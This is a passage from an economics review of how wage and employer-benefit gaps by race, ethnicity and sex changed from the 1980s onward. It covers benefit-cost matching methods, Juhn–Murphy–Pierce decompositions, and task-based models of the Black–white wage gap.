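The Census Bureau's own *Measuring the Dollar Value of Employer-Provided Health Insurance Contribution*, a 2017 working paper, concluded that the older model substantially underestimates what employers pay. The older model also used race to predict contributions, so it may have carried racial differences from 1977 into later estimates. The newer model has better cost data but shares the matching method's weakness. The employer survey does not record workers' sex or race, so Janicki and colleagues matched workers to employers by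 characteristics such as industry, location, firm size and type of plan. This would hide any difference between workers who are alike in those respects, and the true ratios could be lower.

Even so, the comparison suggests that the matching method overstates racial and ethnic gaps in health insurance. If the newer ratios are right, Hispanic men's health benefits would be about 72 percent of white men's, instead of 58 percent. Health insurance makes up a little over a third of voluntary benefits, so Hispanic men's overall benefit ratio would rise from 48 to about 53 cents, still 10 cents below their wage ratio.

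For Black workers, the same correction removes much of the difference between the wage and benefit gaps. Black men's benefit ratio would rise from 62 to about 66 cents, compared with 69 cents for wages. Black women's would rise from 74 to about 78 cents, compared with 79 cents for wages. These calculations are approximate because they mix medians with coverage rates and apply 2010 ratios to 2015. But they suggest that the evidence for wider gaps in benefits than in wages is much stronger for Hispanic workers than for Black workers.

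A small survey in 1987 avoided the matching problem by asking employers about named workers. According to Haber's *Estimates of Employer Contributions for Health Insurance by Worker Characteristics*, the Census Bureau asked 1,352 employees for permission to contact their employers. Only 42 percent agreed, and the survey produced 330 usable replies.

Haber then compared contributions for workers with similar wages, education, hours and type of plan. A family plan cost employers 87 percent more than an individual plan, and contributions also rose with wages. Sex and race had no statistically significant effect. White workers received about 7 percent more than similar nonwhite workers, but the sample was too small to tell whether this difference was due to chance.

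Haber used these results to estimate contributions for 9,110 covered workers in a larger survey. The estimates for women were 79 percent of those for men, and the estimates for nonwhite workers were 89 percent of those for white workers. The contrast with the adjusted results suggests that employers did not pay much less toward the same kind of plan for women. Women had lower wages and may have chosen individual plans more often. Because the choice of plan varies within a matching cell, the method of Kristal and colleagues would miss any part of the gender gap that comes from it.

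### Earlier estimates of total compensation

Earlier researchers had less detailed cost data. Hersch and White-Means (1993), in *Employer-Sponsored Health and Pension Benefits and the Gender/Race Wage Gap*, added average benefit costs for 21 industry groups to household survey records. The costs came from a Chamber of Commerce survey of about 1,000 companies that volunteered to take part. Differences in observable characteristics explained less than half of the compensation gap between white men and other workers. Among workers with benefits, those characteristics explained more of the gap in total compensation than of the gap in wages.

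Chung (2003), in *Fringe Benefits and Inequality in the Labor Market*, used the same kind of industry data to study inequality among workers in general. Measured inequality was higher, and grew faster between 1987 and 1994, when benefits were counted. Chung attributed the faster growth to health insurance, which less-skilled workers lost at a greater rate as their incomes fell.

The main advantage of the later method is that it uses wage deciles, which separate a hospital's cleaners from its surgeons in a way that industry averages alone do not. This matters because benefits per dollar of wages differ so much between low-paid and high-paid jobs. The Bureau's employer survey is also a representative sample, whereas companies that volunteer for a benefits survey may be unusually generous.

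An earlier study, *The Gender Pay Gap, Fringe Benefits, and Occupational Crowding*, used young adults' own reports of their benefits from a 1991 survey covering seven occupational groups. Women had significantly lower wages than men in six of the groups, but scored significantly lower in only one on an index that included benefits. This supports the idea that benefits can offset part of women's wage disadvantage within an occupation. However, an index of benefits may be less precise than a wage, which would make a real gap harder to detect.

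### Evidence since 2015

No published study appears to have extended the full series beyond 2015, although both surveys continue. One check on the series is no longer possible for recent years because the household survey's estimate of employers' health contributions is available only from 1992 to 2018, according to IPUMS's documentation for the variable, *EMCONTRB*.

The study that comes closest to extending these estimates covers only manufacturing. *The Role of Between-Workplace Segregation in Ethnoracial Benefits Inequalities*, an August 2026 conference paper, uses confidential Census Bureau records for 2000 to 2021 to examine whether Black, Latino, Native American and Asian workers have jobs in workplaces with lower benefits than the workplaces of comparable white workers. Estimates based on wage deciles and broad sectors do not capture such differences between employers. The paper concludes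 that benefits are important to racial inequality, but its abstract does not give the size of the gap.

More recent figures for the whole workforce cover access to benefits, not their cost. *Inequitable Access to Employer-Sponsored Benefits, Financial Stability, and Employee Turnover* (Rao and Burke, 2025) uses a national internet panel with about 11,500 yearly responses from workers between 2021 and 2023. The table gives the percentage of workers who said their employer offered each benefit.

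| | Health insurance, 2021 | Health insurance, 2023 | Retirement account, 2021 | Retirement account, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 71 | 73 | 62 | 66 |
| Women | 61 | 68 | 53 | 62 |
| White | 66 | 72 | 59 | 66 |
| All other groups | 64 | 67 | 53 | 60 |

The gender gap in access to health insurance halved in two years, while the racial and ethnic gap grew from 2 to 5 percentage points. The 2-point gap in 2021 was not statistically significant, so the evidence that it grew is weak. Rao and Burke combined Black, Hispanic, Asian and all other nonwhite workers into one group to get a large enough sample. Asian workers' high average pay may therefore hide wider gaps for Black and Hispanic workers.

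In 2026, employers still spent less on benefits relative to wages in the lowest-paid jobs, the pattern behind the 1982–2015 results. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' March figures for private industry imply that employers spent about 11 cents on voluntary benefits, including bonuses and overtime, for each dollar of wages near the 10th percentile, 33 cents at the median and 38 cents near the 90th. Groups with a large share of the lowest-paid jobs are therefore still likely to have a wider gap in benefits than in wages.

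## Statistical decompositions of the changing gaps

Employers spend less on benefits per dollar of wages in low-paid jobs, so a group's benefits depend heavily on where its jobs rank by pay. Between the early 1980s and 2011–2015, 37 percent of the growth in white women's jobs was in the second-highest fifth of jobs by pay, while 43 percent of the growth in Hispanic women's jobs was in the lowest fifth. Statistical decompositions estimate how much of the change in the wage and benefit gaps came from such shifts, and how much came from changes in what employers pay for education, occupation and other characteristics.

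### Job growth by pay level

Kristal and colleagues combined 85 occupations with 19 industries to make 1,615 possible jobs. They ranked these by median weekly earnings and divided them into fifths, each with about 20 percent of all employees in the early 1980s. They repeated the ranking for 2011–2015. In the table, the number before each slash is the percentage of a group's workers who were in that fifth in the early 1980s, and the number after it is the percentage of the group's later job growth that occurred there.

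| | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 11 / 17 | 12 / 12 | 25 / 17 | 21 / 24 | 31 / 30 |
| White women | 28 / 19 | 28 / 10 | 14 / 15 | 20 / 37 | 9 / 19 |
| Black men | 21 / 30 | 21 / 11 | 25 / 15 | 18 / 26 | 15 / 18 |
| Black women | 39 / 37 | 26 / 16 | 12 / 12 | 17 / 24 | 6 / 11 |
| Hispanic men | 22 / 25 | 21 / 21 | 26 / 24 | 15 / 16 | 15 / 14 |
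| Hispanic women | 39 / 43 | 30 / 18 | 14 / 13 | 12 / 18 | 6 / 8 |

Kristal and colleagues' figures suggest a milder pattern for Black and Hispanic women than their phrase "swimming downstream" implies. The top two fifths accounted for 23 percent of Black women's jobs at the start and 35 percent of their job growth. For Hispanic women the figures were 18 and 26 percent, although the lowest fifth's share also rose. Both groups fell behind mainly because white women, for whom the figures were 29 and 56 percent, moved up much faster.

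Black men's job growth was weak in the middle and strong near both ends. Computers that replaced routine work could have caused this, but so could import competition that closed factories.

The more a group's employment grows, the closer its final distribution of jobs comes to the distribution of its growth. A group that starts with 20 percent of its jobs in the lowest fifth and has 40 percent of its growth there ends with 30 percent of its jobs there if its employment doubles, but only 22 percent if its employment grows by a tenth. Hispanic employment grew much faster than white employment, so the growth figures are a better guide to the jobs Hispanic workers now hold than to those white workers hold.

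Low-wage jobs also lost benefits. Almost all workers had paid leave in the early 1980s, but by 2015 only 65 percent of those near the 10th percentile of wages did, compared with 97 percent of those near the 90th. For sick leave, the figures were 24 and 87 percent.

### The Juhn–Murphy–Pierce method

Juhn, Murphy and Pierce developed their method in 1991 to study why Black men's wages had stopped catching up with white men's. They found that changes in education and experience narrowed the wage gap between 1979 and 1987, while changes in the returns to both widened it by a similar amount.

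The method begins with a separate regression for each group at the start and end of the period. Each regression estimates how much extra pay, in log points, goes with each characteristic. For the gender gap, let *X* be the average of a characteristic, such as the share of workers with a degree, and let Δ*X* be men's average minus women's. Let *b* be the return on the characteristic, with *m* for men, *f* for women, 0 for the start and 1 for the end. Then

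effect of changing characteristics = (Δ*X*₁ − Δ*X*₀) × *b*₁ₘ

effect of changing returns = Δ*X*₀ × (*b*₁ₘ − *b*₀ₘ)

effect of changing unexplained gaps = *X*₁f × (*b*₁ₘ − *b*₁f) − *X*₀f × (*b*₀ₘ − *b*₀f).

The three effects, summed over all the characteristics and the regression's constant term, equal the total change in the gap. The unexplained part is the difference in pay that would remain if women had the same measured characteristics as men but kept their own returns.

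Suppose 30 percent of group A and 15 percent of group B have degrees at the start, and 40 and 20 percent at the end. A degree adds 0.40 log points to pay in group A at the start and 0.60 at the end, compared with 0.30 and 0.50 in group B. Workers without degrees earn the same in both groups. The pay gap widens by 0.065 log points, from 0.075 to 0.140. Changing characteristics account for 0.030 of the increase (0.05 × 0.60), changing returns for another 0.030 (0.15 × 0.20), and the change in the unexplained gap for the remaining 0.005. Changing characteristics widen the gap even though group B's share with degrees rose, because group A's share rose by more percentage points.

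The split between characteristics and returns depends partly on convention. If the calculation had valued the change in degrees at the starting return of 0.40, characteristics would account for 0.020 and returns for 0.040. The choice of whose returns to use also matters, and Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010) say in *Decomposition Methods in Economics* that there is no right answer. Kristal and colleagues used men's returns for the gender gap and white workers' returns for the racial and ethnic gaps. Their main result did not change when they repeated the gender calculation with women's returns.

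Their regressions include education, years since leaving school, weekly hours, about 80 occupations, government employment, unionization, and demographic characteristics such as marriage, children and region. The table compares 1982–1985 with 2012–2015, in log points. A minus sign means the change narrowed the gap.

| | Characteristics | Returns | Unexplained | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
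| Women and men: wages | −0.1135 | +0.0137 | −0.0978 | −0.1976 |
| Women and men: benefits | −0.1862 | +0.0406 | −0.1353 | −0.2809 |
| Black and white men: wages | −0.0168 | +0.0449 | −0.0344 | −0.0062 |
| Black and white men: benefits | −0.0328 | +0.0779 | −0.0302 | +0.0150 |
| Black and white women: wages | +0.0783 | +0.0288 | +0.0531 | +0.1602 |
| Black and white women: benefits | +0.1293 | +0.0630 | +0.0895 | +0.2818 |
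| Hispanic and white men: wages | +0.0864 | +0.0373 | −0.0214 | +0.1023 |
| Hispanic and white men: benefits | +0.1304 | +0.0653 | −0.0111 | +0.1847 |
| Hispanic and white women: wages | +0.1485 | +0.0229 | +0.0224 | +0.1938 |
| Hispanic and white women: benefits | +0.2283 | +0.0540 | +0.0511 | +0.3334 |

Changing returns disadvantaged the lower-paid group in every comparison, more in benefits than in wages, but they were the largest influence only for Black men.

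The next table shows the main contributions to the change in each benefit gap. The first five rows are effects of changing characteristics.

| | Women and men | Black and white men | Black and white women | Hispanic and white men | Hispanic and white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | −0.0318 | −0.0273 | +0.0294 | +0.0342 | +0.0466 |
| Experience | −0.0095 | +0.0216 | +0.0210 | +0.0365 | +0.0224 |
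| Weekly hours | −0.0186 | +0.0010 | +0.0349 | +0.0071 | +0.0451 |
| Occupation | −0.0390 | −0.0102 | +0.0278 | +0.0433 | +0.0787 |
| Unionization | −0.0704 | −0.0189 | +0.0107 | −0.0227 | +0.0116 |
| Returns on education | −0.0036 | +0.0164 | +0.0213 | +0.0212 | +0.0380 |
| Returns on occupation | +0.0290 | +0.0336 | +0.0204 | +0.0152 | +0.0192 |

### Women's gains and men's losses

Relative to men's, women's wages rose 22 percent (0.1976 log points) and their benefits rose 32 percent (0.2809 log points). Changing characteristics account for 57 percent of the narrowing of the wage gap between women and men and 66 percent of the narrowing of the benefit gap.

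Falling unionization, which affected men most, accounts for 0.0704 of the 0.2809 log-point rise in women's benefits relative to men's. About a quarter of women's relative gain therefore reflects men's losses rather than improvement in women's jobs. If unionization had not fallen, women's benefits would have risen 23 percent relative to men's. Falling unionization accounts for less of the narrowing in the wage gap, about 14 percent.

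Other data support the result for wages. Blau (2018), in *What Do We Know About the Gender Wage Gap?*, applied the same method to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that follows families over time. Unionization accounted for 12.3 percent of the narrowing of the gap among full-time workers between 1980 and 2010. Blau also controlled for industry, which Kristal and colleagues did not.

The missing control for industry matters more for benefits. The household survey's annual supplement has no data on union membership, so Kristal and colleagues assigned each worker the unionization rate for their industry and region, using 18 industries and four regions. They had also estimated benefits from wage decile and broad industrial sector. A unionized industry may therefore appear to have good benefits because of its unions or because of something else about its sector. Some of the 0.0704 could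 reflect men's departure from manufacturing, whatever the reason for it.

Most effects are larger for benefits than for wages because the matching method assigns more benefits per dollar of wages to better-paid workers. A change that moves women into better-paid jobs therefore usually narrows the benefit gap more than the wage gap. The benefit gap narrowed by 0.0833 log points more than the wage gap did. Unionization accounts for 0.0431 of that difference, about half, but the estimate of its effect is the least certain.

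Women made these gains even though changing returns worked against them. The NBER Reporter (2001), the newsletter of the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes women in the 1980s as "swimming upstream" because rewards rose for experience and for work in mostly male occupations and industries. Over the longer period that Kristal and colleagues studied, the return on education hardly affected the gender gap, but higher pay for long hours widened the gap in wages by 0.0168 log points and the gap in benefits by 0.0231.

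Blau found that the gender wage gap narrowed less among high earners. At the 10th percentile, women's wages rose from 63 percent of men's in 1980 to 82 percent in 2010, while at the 90th percentile they rose from 63 percent to 74 percent. Occupation accounted for 11 percent of the average wage gap in 1980 and 33 percent in 2010, so later changes in demand for particular occupations could affect the gap more than they would have in 1980.

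### Black men

Better characteristics narrowed the benefit gap between Black and white men by 0.0328 log points, but changes in the returns to those characteristics widened it by 0.0779. A decline in the unexplained gap offset only part of this, so the gap ended slightly wider. If returns had stayed the same, Black men's benefits would have risen more than 6 percent relative to white men's instead of falling by 1.5 percent.

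Education contributed most to the improvement in characteristics. Unionization contributed another 0.0189, which probably means it fell more in white men's industries and regions than in Black men's. As with women, some of the relative improvement came from the better-paid group's losses.

Returns on education and occupation together widened the benefit gap by 0.0500. Most of the rest came from returns on weekly hours and on demographic characteristics such as marriage and region. These returns could be related to technology, for example if computers raised pay in particular regions, but less directly.

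### Black women and Hispanic workers

Black women's wages fell 15 percent relative to white women's, and their benefits fell 25 percent. Characteristics account for 46 percent of the widening in benefits, returns for 22 percent and the unexplained gap for 32 percent. Kristal and colleagues emphasize the steeper decline in unionization among Black women, but it accounts for less than 4 percent of the widening. Changes in weekly hours and education each contributed about three times as much. Education could widen the gap without any fall in Black women's education, as long as white women's rose faster.

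Among Hispanic workers, changing characteristics account for 71 percent of the widening in the benefit gap for men and 68 percent for women. Occupation contributed the most for both, and its effect on Hispanic women's benefits, 0.0787 log points, was twice its effect on their wages. A higher return to education widened the benefit gap for men by 0.0212 log points and the wage gap by 0.0050.

Immigration makes these results harder to interpret because the regressions do not identify immigrants. The decomposition therefore cannot separate the arrival of people with little schooling from a loss of good jobs among Hispanic workers already in the United States.

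### Returns and technology

No variable in these regressions measures technology. Returns on education and occupation are the closest substitute, because computers are thought to have raised the value of college-educated and professional work. If computers caused the entire change in both returns, they would account, through this channel, for 15 percent of the widening in the benefit gap for Black women, 20 percent for Hispanic men and 17 percent for Hispanic women.

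Technology's effect could be larger than these percentages. When a machine eliminates a factory job and the worker has to take a cleaning job instead, the decomposition counts the change in occupation as a change in the worker's characteristics. If the factory had a union, part of the lost pay is counted under unionization.

The percentages could also be far too high, because forces other than technology change returns. *Changes in Earnings Differentials in the 1980s* attributes much of the change in the extra pay for education to shifts between industries and occupations, the falling real minimum wage, union decline and the supply of educated workers. Technology may have caused some of the shifts between industries, but trade did too. The extra pay for education rose more clearly among white workers than among Black workers. A decomposition that uses white workers' returns may therefore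 misjudge how the change affected Black workers, and the error would end up in the unexplained part.

A general rise in the value of a degree also cannot easily explain why a pay gap would grow among college graduates. *What Went Wrong?* (1991) found that from the mid-1970s through the 1980s, the earnings gap between young Black and white men widened most among college graduates and in the Midwest. Its explanations include shifts in employment across industries and regions, the minimum wage, union decline and rapid growth in the number of Black graduates relative to white graduates.

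Even with a good measure of technology, a decomposition would be limited by its assumption, which Fortin and colleagues point out, that a change for one group leaves everyone else's pay unchanged. If unions disappeared, for example, nonunion wages would probably change too. Using industry-wide unionization rates captures some of these effects within an industry and region, but not elsewhere in the economy.

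These results also cannot identify the contribution of a single type of work, such as clerical jobs. A regression estimates the return on each occupation or industry relative to an arbitrarily chosen omitted category. In an example from Fortin and colleagues, changing the omitted industry nearly tripled the estimated effect of women's low share of manufacturing jobs, while the total effect of all industries stayed the same. The choice of omitted category therefore does not affect the totals for education and occupation, but it would affect a finer breakdown.

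### The unexplained part and discrimination

Blau gives four possible reasons for a decline in women's unexplained gap, which researchers often treat as an estimate of discrimination: less discrimination, improvement in characteristics that surveys don't measure, changes in which women work, and rising demand for women's labor relative to men's. Technology could contribute to the last. If machines reduced the value of physical strength, women's relative pay could rise without any change in their education or in employers' attitudes.

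How much of a wage gap remains unexplained depends on what a survey records. Kristal and colleagues had to estimate work experience from age and schooling, so a woman who left work for ten years to raise children appears to have the same experience as a man of the same age and schooling who never stopped. By their estimate, experience accounts for only 3 percent of the narrowing in the gender wage gap. Blau, who had data on actual experience, estimated its share at 17.6 percent. Fortin and colleagues describe a study of one generation of workers in which lifetime experience and other characteristics explained all but 0.036 log points of a 0.233 log point gender wage gap in 2000.

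The choice of controls can change the direction of the trend. The Economic Policy Institute, a research group that focuses on low- and middle-income workers, adjusted for education, experience and region and found that the unexplained Black–white wage gap grew from 8.6 percent in 1979 to 14.9 percent in 2019. Kristal and colleagues, who also controlled for occupation and hours, found that the unexplained wage gap narrowed for Black men and widened for Black women.

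Juhn, Murphy and Pierce also tried to divide the unexplained gap. They used the spread of pay among workers with the same measured characteristics as the price of unobserved skills. When the spread widens, a group that ranks low on these skills falls further behind even if discrimination does not increase. Yun (2007), in *Wage Differentials, Discrimination and Inequality*, warns that this step requires strong assumptions. Treating unobserved skill as a single quantity is especially doubtful when technology is changing. If employers begin to pay more for cognitive ability and less for manual ability, workers' rankings change, and a single price cannot describe the shift. Kristal and colleagues avoided this problem by not dividing the unexplained part.

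The explained part can contain discrimination too because, as Fortin and colleagues note, group membership can affect the characteristics a regression adjusts for, such as occupation. The same problem affects decompositions of changes over time. When the return on managerial work rises, the decomposition attributes the wider gap to changing returns, even if Black workers would have shared in the increase had employers promoted them.

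## Job task records and models of the Black–white wage gap

A decomposition can show that employers began paying more for professional work than for clerical work, but not whether computers were the reason. To find out, researchers need to know what people in each occupation do, and economists have used government job descriptions for this, mainly to study why Black men's pay stopped catching up with white men's around 1980. Two models link the stall to task changes consistent with the spread of computers, while a rival account attributes much of it to imports from Japan. These studies all measure wages, earnings, jobs or replies to job applications, not benefits.

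### How researchers score occupations

The Department of Labor compiled its *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* in 1939 to help employment offices match job seekers with openings. The department's raters scored jobs on requirements such as strength, finger dexterity and numerical skill. The department revised the dictionary several times, including in 1977, and replaced it in 1998 with a database called O\*NET. Researchers combine related ratings into a score for each kind of task. *Task-Based Discrimination* (Hurst, Rubinstein and Shimizu, 2024) uses four such scores.

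| Task | What the score measures | Occupations with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Reasoning, problem-solving, managing and persuading | Engineers, accountants, managers |
| Routine | Repetitive work, or precise work to set standards | Secretaries, bank tellers, machinists |
| Manual | Coordination of eye, hand and foot | Drivers, electricians, firefighters |
| Contact | Dealing with co-workers, customers or the public | Sales clerks, waiters, lawyers |

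The first three scores come from the 1977 dictionary. Hurst and colleagues created the contact score from O\*NET ratings because they expected discrimination to matter most where workers deal with other people.

Each score shows how many standard deviations an occupation is above or below the average occupation. Civil engineers score 2.3 for abstract tasks and 1.2 for routine ones, while mail carriers score −0.8 and −1.5. By this measure, civil engineering is more routine than delivering mail, because engineers have to meet exact standards.

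Dicandia (2026), in *Technological Change and Racial Wage Gaps*, uses a measure that avoids this problem by setting routine tasks against the others:

routine intensity = ln(routine) − ln(abstract) − ln(manual).

A job that rates 6 for routine tasks, 1 for manual tasks and 2 for abstract tasks has a routine intensity of 1.10. If it rated 6 for abstract tasks instead, its routine intensity would be zero. Dicandia counts the top third of occupations as routine-intensive. The ten highest include secretaries, bank tellers, file clerks and cashiers, but also pharmacists, so the measure is fairly rough.

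Everyone in an occupation gets the same task score. If an accounting firm gave its white accountants the clients and its Black accountants the bookkeeping, the scores would show no difference between them. Fixed scores also miss changes in what an occupation involves. *Tasks and Black-white Inequality over the Long Twentieth Century* (Gray, O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this second problem by combining ratings from the 1940s with ratings from 1977. Between the two sets, cashiers fell from the 84th to the 44th percentile in analytic tasks, which Gray and colleagues link to barcode scanners.

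Hurst and colleagues found that occupations' scores changed little relative to one another between 1977 and 2021. Fixed scores are therefore less of a problem for comparing Black and white workers than for measuring how work has changed.

### Tasks by race since 1900

Gray and colleagues tracked physical, analytic and routine-manual tasks (repetitive work requiring dexterity, as in factories) from 1900 to 2021. They ranked each occupation by percentile against the 1950 workforce. Black workers began moving into better-paid analytic work at least a generation after white workers did.

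In 1900, Black workers' jobs ranked at least 10 percentiles higher than white workers' jobs in physical demands, which is about the difference between a farm laborer and a mechanic. By 1940 the gap had grown to 20 percentiles because white workers had moved into lighter work. Black workers' jobs ranked about 30 percentiles lower in analytic tasks. It took until 1960 for Black workers' jobs to be, on average, no more physically demanding than white workers' jobs had been in 1900.

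The gaps narrowed between 1940 and 1980, mostly after 1960. The difference in routine-manual work disappeared, and the differences in physical and analytic work shrank by more than half. The Civil Rights Act opened many jobs to Black workers, and mechanization also helped narrow the gaps. The mechanical cotton picker, introduced in 1949, reduced the heavy farm labor that many Black Southerners did. Since 1980 the remaining gaps have hardly changed.

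In 1940, employers paid Black men a smaller premium than white men for analytic work. By 2000, the premiums for each kind of task were nearly the same for both groups. Gray and colleagues estimate that if Black men did the same tasks as white men, the wage gap would be about 20 percent smaller today. Before 1970, it would have been up to 50 percent smaller. Most of today's gap is therefore between Black and white men whose occupations have similar task scores.

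Task differences may matter more when jobs disappear. Gray and colleagues followed men over ten years, using linked census records for 1900 to 1940 and a survey of families for recent decades. Among men who started in highly routine-manual jobs, white men were more likely to move up into analytic work and Black men to move down into physical work. In the census records, racial differences in later tasks remained even among men who started in the same occupation, industry and county. Most models instead assume that Black and white workers who lose the same routine job have the same prospects.

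Schooling may explain some of this, but censuses before 1940 recorded only whether people could read and write. The study also does not track the arrival of any particular machine. But if the pattern holds for jobs lost to machines, a technology that removed the same number of routine jobs from Black and white workers would still widen the pay gap between them.

### Rising returns to abstract tasks

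In 1960, 2 percent of employed Black men with college degrees worked in sales and 3 percent in engineering, compared with 12 and 14 percent of white men with degrees. By 2018, about 10 percent of each group worked in sales, but white graduates were still twice as likely as Black graduates to be engineers. Tasks in general followed the same pattern. Among men with similar schooling, Black men's jobs in 1960 scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than white men's on contact tasks and 0.25 lower on abstract tasks. By 2018, the contact gap had almost disappeared, but the abstract gap was about as wide as before.

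Hurst and colleagues built a model to explain this difference and its effect on wages. It covers Black and white men born in the United States, aged 25 to 54 and not self-employed. A white man's log wage in occupation *o* is

*A* + *A*ₒ + Σ *β*ₖ × *τ*ₒₖ × *φ*ₖ,

and a Black man's is

*A* + *A*ᵇ + *A*ₒ + Σ *β*ₖ × *τ*ₒₖ × (*φ*ₖ + *η*ₖ + *δ*ₖ).

Here *β*ₖ is the price employers pay for task *k*, *τ*ₒₖ is how much of the task the occupation requires, and *φ*ₖ is the worker's own skill at it. *η*ₖ is the average racial gap in that skill, which Hurst and colleagues attribute to past and present discrimination, for example in schooling. *δ*ₖ is pay discrimination in task *k*, and *A*ᵇ is a general barrier that lowers Black men's pay by the same proportion in every occupation. *A* and *A*ₒ are constants for the year and the occupation.

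Another barrier, *γ*ₖ, affects which jobs Black men hold but not what they earn in them. Employers may refuse to hire Black men for jobs that involve a certain task, or hostile customers and co-workers may make those jobs unpleasant.

The model separates these barriers by comparing the jobs Black men hold with what they earn. If Black men are rare in occupations that require a task, the combined barrier *η* + *δ* + *γ* must be large. If those who hold such jobs earn less for the task, part of the barrier is in skills or pay, and *γ* is the remainder.

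Comparisons of Black and white men's pay need to be corrected for selection. When Black men face high barriers to a kind of work, those who get in tend to be unusually good at it, so they may be treated unequally even when their pay equals that of white men. In the model's estimates, this selection was strong for abstract tasks and weak for contact tasks.

*γ* makes up nearly all of the barrier for contact tasks. Black men in contact jobs earned about as much as similar white men, so a lack of skill can't explain why so few held those jobs in 1960. Hurst and colleagues conclude that the racial gap in contact work is a good gauge of discrimination. Survey data support this. In 1980 the contact gap was wider in states where white residents expressed more racial prejudice. Prejudice accounted for 44 percent of the variation between states in the contact gap, but only 6 percent in the abstract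 gap.

The barrier to abstract tasks consists mostly of differences in skills and pay. To separate the two, Hurst and colleagues used tests that young people took before starting work. The racial gap in cognitive test scores was about one standard deviation among people in their teens or early twenties in 1979, and about 0.6 among teenagers in 1997. By this method, skills account for about half of the barrier. That estimate is uncertain because test scores may not predict job performance equally well for Black and white workers.

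These barriers became more costly as the estimated price of abstract tasks rose from 0.75 in 1980 to 1.02 in 2018. The prices of routine and contact tasks hardly changed. Suppose a white man has a skill of 1 and a job with an abstract content of 1. Barriers leave an equally skilled Black man in a job with an abstract content of 0.8, where his employer pays him as if his skill were 0.8. His return is 0.64 times the price of abstract tasks, which is 0.36 times the price less than the white man's. That gap is 0.27 log points in 1980 and 0.37 in 2018, even though the barriers are the same.

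The table gives the model's estimates for the actual wage gap, which was 0.229 log points in 1980. A minus sign means the gap narrowed.

| Contribution to the change in the gap, log points | 1960–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to tasks | close to 0 | +0.070 |
| Skill gaps, discrimination and other barriers specific to Black men | −0.20 | −0.054 |

If returns to tasks had stayed the same after 1980, the Black–white wage gap would have narrowed by about a quarter. Instead it grew slightly. About 45 percent of the effect of changing returns arose because fewer Black men held jobs with many abstract tasks, and 37 percent arose because those who held such jobs gained less than white men did. The rest came from changes in which jobs people chose.

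Nearly all of the offsetting improvement of 0.054 comes from the general barrier *A*ᵇ, which captures whatever the task terms do not explain. Hurst and colleagues attribute the improvement to less discrimination and smaller skill gaps, but *A*ᵇ could also reflect better schools, minimum wages or changes in unions. The decline of discrimination in contact work did little to raise average wages, because most of the men who moved into contact jobs could earn nearly as much elsewhere.

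A simpler calculation gives a similar result for task returns. Hurst and colleagues predicted each man's wage from his job's tasks and his schooling, applying white men's returns to both Black and white men. The predicted racial gap widened by about 0.05 log points between 1980 and 2018. The gap stayed roughly constant when they held task returns at their 1980 level, and it narrowed by about 0.03 log points when they also held returns to education constant. Changing returns to tasks therefore mattered about as much as rising returns to education.

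Neither calculation identifies what made abstract tasks more valuable, so the 0.070 is not a measure of the effect of computers alone.

### Black men in routine-intensive jobs

Dicandia found that the share of white men in routine-intensive jobs fell from 23 to 19 percent between 1980 and 2000, while the share of Black men in those jobs rose. The difference came from men with no more than a high school diploma, and the increase among Black men was largest for those aged 20 to 30. Standard models of computerization predict that workers of every group will leave routine jobs.

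Gray and colleagues found no such divergence in routine-manual scores, which fell by similar amounts for Black and white workers after 1980. The two results probably differ because routine-manual tasks are typical of factories, whereas many routine-intensive occupations are clerical. Gray and colleagues also include women in this comparison. Black men's growing share of routine-intensive jobs therefore does not show that they were moving into every kind of routine work.

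Dicandia explains the increase with a model of three kinds of jobs. A worker's output is *α* + *β* × ability. Ability makes no difference in manual jobs, some difference in routine jobs and the most difference in abstract jobs. Computers raise *α* and lower *β* in routine jobs, so more people can do them and skill matters less. For example, desktop publishing software let less skilled workers do typesetting, which had been a job for expert typographers.

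Employers can't see ability directly. They see a signal, such as an impression from an interview, and the model assumes that this signal is less precise for Black applicants. A careful employer relies less on an imprecise signal and more on the average:

expected ability = average + weight × (signal − average),

weight = variance of ability ÷ (variance of ability + variance of the error in the signal).

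Suppose average ability is 100 in both groups, and employers give the signal a weight of one-half for white applicants and one-quarter for Black applicants. If a white applicant and a Black applicant both have a signal of 120, the employer expects an ability of 110 from the white applicant and 105 from the Black applicant. If both have a signal of 80, the employer expects 90 from the white applicant and 95 from the Black applicant. Employers therefore judge more Black applicants to be close to average, and fewer to be suited to abstract jobs.

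The table continues this invented example, with a standard deviation of 15 for ability. Pay is in arbitrary units, and everyone takes the job that pays them most.

| | Before computers | After computers |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in manual jobs | 100 | 100 |
| Pay in routine jobs | 2 + expected ability | 28 + 0.75 × expected ability |
| Pay in abstract jobs | 1.25 × expected ability − 26 | 1.25 × expected ability − 26 |
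| Expected ability of routine workers | 98 to 112 | 96 to 108 |
| White men in routine jobs | 44.6% | 42.2% |
| Black men in routine jobs | 55.0% | 56.0% |

Workers whose ability employers estimate at 96 to 98 now do routine jobs instead of manual ones, and those estimated at 108 to 112 have left routine jobs for abstract ones, where they now earn more. Among white men, 7.2 percent enter routine work and 9.6 percent leave it. Among Black men, 9.8 percent enter and 8.8 percent leave, because employers rate more of them near the average and fewer far above it.

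The model shows only that computers could have had this effect. With different parameter values, both groups would leave routine work. Dicandia does not measure how precisely employers judge Black and white applicants. The model also implies that a smaller share of Black men than of white men do manual work, which Dicandia acknowledges is wrong. Allowing average ability to differ between the groups would fix this, and discrimination could create such a difference by discouraging Black workers from investing in skills.

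Falling discrimination is another possible explanation. Bank tellers and cashiers do routine work but also deal with customers, and Hurst and colleagues estimate that barriers to work involving contact with people were falling in these years. Black men may have been entering jobs that had previously excluded them just as those jobs were losing value.

### Results by wage level and place

The average wage gap between Black and white men hardly changed between 1980 and 2000, but the gap narrowed in the lower half of the wage distribution and widened in the upper half. Dicandia used a decomposition to explain the change at each percentile.

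Across most of the wage distribution, Black and white men's returns to the same characteristics became more alike, which narrowed the wage gap. Changes in the men's characteristics widened it, mainly because of occupation. Clerical work was the only occupational group where changes in who held the jobs noticeably widened the gap. Gains in Black men's education narrowed the gap in the lower half of the distribution, but education widened it in the upper half because the racial gap in college graduation had grown.

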